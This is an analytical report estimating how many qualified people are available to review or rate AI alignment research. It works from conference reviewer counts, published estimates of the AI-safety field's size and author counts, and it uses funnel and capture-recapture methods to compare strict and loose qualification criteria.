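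The institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its announcement, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The independent panel saw only the shortlist, about one application in eight. If the sponsors shared a view of which approaches were promising, rival ideas could have been rejected before anyone outside that group read them. The funded work ranges from mathematics to economics and cognitive science, which is some evidence against a narrow selection, though people from different disciplines can still share a view of alignment.

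Both documents list criteria for proposals, but neither lists any for the people who assess them. The announcement describes the assessors only as "expert reviewers and a moderation board". The institute does name the project's expert advisers, who include a psychologist, theoretical computer scientists and the head of Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation. These advisers guide the fund's direction but do not necessarily score applications.

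Technical reviewers from inside and outside ARIA, a British research-funding agency, evaluate proposals for its Safeguarded AI programme, but a programme director makes the decision. ARIA expects proposals to be strong on some criteria and weak on others. One reviewer's low mark on one criterion therefore probably matters less there than at the Alignment Project.

MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, has to choose among prospective mentors. For its winter 2024–25 programme, 87 of them asked for a total of 223 fellows, and MATS expected to accept 80. It chooses mentors based on expert opinions about research directions and seeks a range of perspectives within the field of existential AI safety. That range reduces the influence of any one school of thought, but a critic of the whole field would have no say.

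The Alignment Journal lets researchers nominate themselves to review specific papers. Editors also consider names suggested by authors or language models, and usually invite at most one of the authors' choices. Editors judge candidates by their research expertise, and the founders' plans set no minimum number of papers. Self-nomination should attract people who want to read the paper closely, but it may also attract the authors' allies and opponents. The founders think this probably creates less bias than letting authors suggest reviewers.

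Reviewers will probably earn $500 to $2,000 per paper. One proposed scale would double the basic fee for an "excellent" review, so reviewers would learn promptly what editors value, but not whether their judgement was right. The ODYSSEY conference tried a similar scheme in 2025, offering $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. The Unjournal, which evaluates published research, took a less formal approach in its *Team Discussion* (2026). It asked participants to suggest evaluators for AI work and was also considering applicants.

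When the Alignment Journal accepts a paper, one reviewer will write a public summary of its strengths, weaknesses and caveats, and the journal will normally name the reviewers. If later research settles some of the points in those summaries, editors could check who was right and use that record to choose reviewers.

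## How the choice of criterion changes the number of raters

Published counts of possible raters range from about 600 to more than 76,000, mainly because the definition of a possible rater varies from count to count.

The ICML figures below come from *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), and the NeurIPS figure comes from a NeurIPS fact sheet (2025). For ICLR, *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) quotes two official counts. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) counted authors of AI safety papers, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated how many people work on technical AI safety. The number of fellows, who are mostly junior people on research training programmes, is a rough forecast from spring 2026.

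| Pool | Date | Count | Unit | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML authors | 2026 | 76,159 | People | Named on a submission |
| ICML reviewers | 2026 | 17,886 | People | On the programme committee as a reviewer |
| NeurIPS reviewers | 2025 | 21,921 | People | In the pool of technical reviewers |
| ICLR reviewers, fact sheet | 2026 | 21,674 | People | Listed as a reviewer |
| ICLR reviewers, retrospective | 2026 | 18,054 | People | Wrote at least one review |
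| Safety authors | 2020–2025 | 13,426 | People | One or more papers with some safety content |
| Repeat safety authors | 2020–2025 | 3,561 | People | Two or more papers on safety or ethics, with some safety content |
| Repeat authors, safety only | 2020–2025 | 1,233 | People | Two or more papers, with no ethics content |
| Technical safety staff | 2025 | 604 | FTEs | Work at one of 67 active organisations |
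| Safety fellows | 2026 | 2,000–2,500 | People per year | Expected to finish a research fellowship |

80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, estimates that several thousand people work on major risks from AI. This group is broader than McAleese's because people can work on those risks through policy as well as technical research.

### Conference pools

Adding the three conferences' reviewer counts together gives about 57,900, using the lower ICLR figure, but this counts many people more than once. If the pools overlapped completely, there would be 21,921 reviewers. The true number is between these two figures, and the organisers could find it by matching reviewers' profiles.

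ICLR's two figures differ by 3,620. Perhaps that many people joined the pool and never wrote a review, but the two documents may also define a reviewer differently. Their counts of accepted submissions also differ, by two papers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* therefore keeps the figures separate and does not calculate a drop-out rate from them. A buyer should prefer the lower figure, because those 18,054 people are known to have written reviews, 76,139 in total, or about 4.2 each.

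The number of people who reviewed for a conference is only a rough guide to how many qualify, because it also depends on how many reviewers the conference needs. ICML (2026) received 24,661 submissions, so at four reviews per paper its 17,886 reviewers would have had to write about 5.5 each. Organisers stop recruiting once they have enough people, so the total leaves out qualified researchers whom nobody asked. It may also include people who don't fully meet the published rule, since ICML reserved the right to relax it.

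A buyer would most like to know how many "high-quality reviewers" (Su and Su's term) there are, but that group has no agreed definition and nobody has published a total.

### How McAleese counted the safety field

McAleese listed 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research, three of which had closed, and estimated the staff of each from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and recent publications. He calls the result "an intuitive guess". His estimates for the active organisations total 604 full-time equivalents. The largest are 50 for the UK's AI Security Institute, 40 for Anthropic, 31 for the evaluation group METR, and 30 each for Google DeepMind and Apart Research.

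One reader was surprised that the post listed so few safety researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40. McAleese replied that he had counted only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of how models work internally). He accepted that he might have undercounted fast-growing companies and missed employees who work on safety some of the time.

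These errors would not change the total much. If Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each had twice as many safety researchers as he listed, the total would rise by 85, or 14%. Missing organisations could matter more. The list includes only one Chinese group, at Peking University, and a small selection of academics, although many university researchers work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation.

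Another reader noticed that McAleese kept revising his figures for past years upwards. In 2022 he had estimated that fewer than 50 people worked in the field in 2016, but in the new version he put that number above 100. If he keeps finding people he had missed in earlier years, the present figure is probably too low as well. The reader suggested an undercount of 50% to 100%, which would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 FTEs in 2025.

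McAleese attributed the revisions partly to added organisations, which supports the reader's argument, and partly to a change in his model. The old model assumed that an organisation started with one person and grew steadily. The new one assumes it has had its present staff since the year it was founded, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010. This change raises the estimates for past years but not the one for 2025, so it explains some of the revisions without implying that the present figure is too low. It also makes growth look slower than it was, so the 21% annual rate he reports is probably an underestimate.

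An FTE count can understate the number of potential raters, because two people who each spend half their time on safety make one FTE, but both could review a paper. It also overstates the time available for rating, since 604 FTEs of safety work would provide far less than 604 FTEs of rating. If everyone gave 2% of their working time to reviews, the field would supply about 12 FTEs, or about 22,000 hours a year. That would be enough for about 900 papers, at eight hours per review and three reviews per paper.

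The fellows outnumber McAleese's FTEs by more than three to one, but they are counted per year, whereas he estimated how many were working at one time. Someone who completes two fellowships may count twice, and some fellows leave the field. Few fellows would meet a requirement of a year in technical AI safety, like the one Surge AI used, unless they had worked in the field before.

### Counting authors of safety papers

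Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences in machine learning, language processing, and AI safety and ethics. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model judge whether each paper belonged. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They labelled an author "pure safety" if the author's papers matched only safety keywords, "pure ethics" if they matched only ethics keywords, and "mixed" if they matched both.

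| Label | One or more papers | Two or more papers | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure safety | 9,634 | 1,233 | 13% |
| Mixed | 3,792 | 2,328 | 61% |
| Pure ethics | 7,264 | 1,003 | 14% |

Requiring a second paper removes 87% of the pure safety authors but only 39% of the mixed ones. Much of this difference probably comes from how authors are labelled, because each additional paper gives an author another chance to match a term from the other list. A researcher with ten safety papers becomes "mixed" if one of them also matches an ethics keyword. A buyer who used only the pure safety figure could exclude some of the most productive people in the field.

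Including all the mixed authors makes the count too high, because some of them have one safety paper and one ethics paper. The number of people with two safety papers is therefore between 1,233 and 3,561.

These authors are also a different group from the one McAleese estimated. Many of them may have helped with one paper on robustness, which Roytburg and Miller count as a safety topic, and then returned to other work. The count omits people who publish only preprints or online essays. It also omits anyone whose only safety paper appeared at ICML or NeurIPS in 2025, because those proceedings were not yet available. The threshold is based only on safety papers, so a machine-learning professor with one safety paper and 50 others counts as a one-paper author here but would easily pass ICML's rule.

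### An earlier dispute about AI talent

Estimates of the number of AI experts varied just as widely in the late 2010s. In 2017 the research institute of Tencent, a Chinese technology company, put the number of AI researchers and practitioners worldwide at 300,000, with about 200,000 in industry and the rest at universities. That year Element AI, a Canadian start-up, estimated that fewer than 10,000 people had the skills for serious AI research.

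The two figures differ by a factor of at least 30, but both could be right, because Tencent's included students and engineers who applied existing methods, while Element AI's was meant to cover only people who could do difficult research. In 2019 Element AI reported that about 22,400 people had published at leading AI conferences in the previous year, and that about 36,500 described themselves as AI specialists on LinkedIn. A company hiring programmers could reasonably have used the largest of these numbers, but it greatly overstates how many people could judge research.

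### From headcount to available raters

Suppose a laboratory has 40 people who work on safety, 20 of them half-time. Its headcount is 40, but it has only 30 full-time equivalents. Suppose also that 25 of the 40 people meet a buyer's qualification criterion and are therefore eligible. Perhaps ten of the 25 would agree to rate papers, and only two of those ten could rate a particular paper because they know its topic and have no conflict of interest.

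A buyer can estimate the last number with a funnel formula, which multiplies the size of the pool by the pass rate at each step:

available raters = *N* × P(eligible) × P(willing, given eligible) × P(suited to the topic, given eligible and willing).

Each rate has to apply to the people who are left after the previous step. Using rates for the whole population instead is a common mistake. Suppose that of 10,000 researchers, 30% have two papers and 20% have worked in alignment for a year. If the two traits are independent, 600 people have both (10,000 × 0.3 × 0.2). But if half of the 2,000 alignment researchers have two papers, 1,000 do.

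The association could also be negative. Some alignment researchers publish mainly online, and if only a tenth of the 2,000 had two papers, 200 people would qualify. The two percentages alone are compatible with any number from 0 to 2,000. The buyer could narrow this range by looking up the publications of 100 randomly chosen alignment researchers, which would take a few hours.

The choice of criterion determines who qualifies as well as how many. In the ICML 2020 experiment, about 17 of 134 candidates met the publication and reviewing requirements and 52 passed the sample review, but only about six met both criteria.

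#### Obliged, willing and reliable

A conference can require people to review, as ICML does with its authors, but a vendor cannot. The 17,886 people who reviewed for ICML therefore cannot all be counted as willing to rate papers for a company. Money might persuade some people who would rather not review for a conference, though it may matter little to senior researchers with well-paid jobs.

Tang and colleagues accepted 88 volunteers to review AI-written papers, and 55 of them (63%) submitted a review. At that rate, a buyer would need to accept about 160 volunteers to get 100 who submit a review.

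Some raters who deliver will not do all the judging themselves. In an anonymous survey after ICML 2026, 22.5% of responding reviewers who were barred from using language models said they had used one anyway. Among those allowed limited use, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use. These shares are far higher than the 1% of reviews in which ICML detected a violation, partly because its hidden phrases missed many kinds of use. Kim, Deng and colleagues received 1,486 responses, including some from area chairs, and rule-breakers may have been more or less likely to answer. Still, a buyer who wants purely human ratings might have to multiply the pool by about 0.8.

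#### Fit with the topic

Restrictions unrelated to competence can also reduce the number of people available to review a paper. At ICML, 7,041 main-track papers came with the requirement that reviewers not use language models. Of the 17,310 main-track reviewers, 5,711 preferred the policy that allowed limited use. If the organisers respected every such preference, at most 11,599 reviewers (67%) could have read those papers, before any screening for expertise.

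A larger pool does not necessarily contain a better match for each paper. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) reports that between 2019 and 2026, the total length of ICLR's reviews grew from 1.9 million to 33.3 million words, while reviewers' mean confidence fell from 3.77 to 3.62 out of 5. Confidence had already fallen to 3.63 by 2023, two years before ICLR began requiring authors to review, so that requirement does not explain most of the fall. Reviewers may have received papers further from their own work, or newcomers may have been more modest. The fall is also small, so it is at most weak evidence of poorer matching.

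ICML's list of more than 16,000 reviewers still lacked suitable people for some papers, so area chairs invited 486 main-track reviewers during the reviewing period to read particular ones. These invited reviewers made up less than 3% of main-track reviewers.

### Estimating how many people are missing from the lists

All these figures omit people nobody listed. Ecologists have the same problem when counting animals and solve it with capture-recapture. They catch and mark some fish, release them, catch a second batch, and use the share of marked fish in that batch to estimate how many live in the lake.

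The method works with lists of names too. Suppose one list has 600 alignment researchers, another has 400, and 120 people are on both. The first list contains 120 of the 400 people on the second, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of everyone in the field, the field has 600 ÷ 0.3 = 2,000 people. In general,

*N* = (first list × second list) ÷ names in common = 600 × 400 ÷ 120 = 2,000.

The two lists together contain 880 different names, so about 1,120 people would be on neither. Chance alone could move the estimate by roughly 260 either way.

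A more serious problem is that people on one list are often more likely to be on the other, because well-known researchers tend to appear on both. Suppose the field really has 3,000 people, of whom 1,000 are well connected.

| Group | True size | On first list | On second list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well connected | 1,000 | 400 | 267 | 107 |
| Others | 2,000 | 200 | 133 | 13 |
| Everyone | 3,000 | 600 | 400 | 120 |

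The lists are independent within each group, but the totals are the same as before, so the formula still gives 2,000, which is a third too low. Applying the formula to each group separately gives about 1,000 and 2,000, which add up to the correct total of 3,000, apart from rounding. A researcher using this method should divide people by something that affects their visibility, such as seniority or country, although no division will account for every reason the lists overlap.

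The estimate can also be too high. If one list came from conference papers and the other from an online forum, researchers who use one might avoid the other, and the small overlap would inflate the estimate. Missed matches would also inflate it. If spelling differences hid 20 of the 120 shared names, the estimate would rise from 2,000 to 2,400.

Nobody can apply the formula to the existing safety counts, because McAleese estimated staff numbers without listing names. Someone would have to copy the names from the organisations' team pages and compare them with the authors Roytburg and Miller found. Both lists would also have to use the same definition of the field, because including people from outside it in one list lowers the overlap and makes the field look larger.

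### Loose, medium and strict criteria compared

The table below applies three criteria to the machine-learning figures and three to the safety figures. For every criterion, it assumes that 30% of the people who meet it would agree to rate papers, and that 10% of those would be suited to a given topic. Both percentages are invented, so the last column is useful only for comparing criteria.

| Field and criterion | People | What the criterion takes for granted | Willing | Suited to the topic |
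|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, loose: submitted to ICML 2026 | 76,159 | Anyone who submits a paper can judge one | 22,848 | 2,285 |
| Machine learning, medium: reviewed for ICML 2026 | 17,886 | Everyone who served was qualified | 5,366 | 537 |
| Machine learning, strict: area chair or senior area chair at ICML 2026 | 1,979 | Seniority goes with competence | 594 | 59 |
| Alignment, loose: one paper with some safety content | 13,426 | Any co-author understood the work | 4,028 | 403 |
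| Alignment, medium: two papers, including mixed authors | 3,561 | An ethics paper can be one of the two | 1,068 | 107 |
| Alignment, strict: two papers, pure safety authors only | 1,233 | Work on ethics counts against a person | 370 | 37 |

The strict alignment criterion yields about a tenth as many raters as the loose one. The buyer could also require a sample review. If 39% of candidates passed, as in the ICML 2020 experiment, the 37 raters would fall to 14, though the candidates in that experiment were students and recent graduates.

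Changing the assumption about willingness has a smaller effect. Every result would halve if 15% agreed instead of 30%, and double if 60% agreed, a fourfold range.

The share of people suited to the topic affects the number of raters most. McAleese's list, which assigns each organisation to a research area, gives some idea of how much this share can vary. Interpretability has 122 of the 604 FTEs, or 20%. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how idealised agents reason and decide, has 8, or 1.3%. With the medium criterion and 30% willingness, these shares would leave about 216 raters for an interpretability paper and 14 for one on agent foundations, a fifteenfold difference.

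Those shares are rough, since McAleese put all of Anthropic's safety staff under interpretability, and people can judge work outside their main area. But a buyer who wanted three raters for each paper on agent foundations, and never used anyone twice, would run out after four papers. Accepting authors with only one paper would raise the pool from 14 to about 53. Inviting mathematicians and decision theorists from outside alignment, who aren't included in any of the safety counts, might add more.
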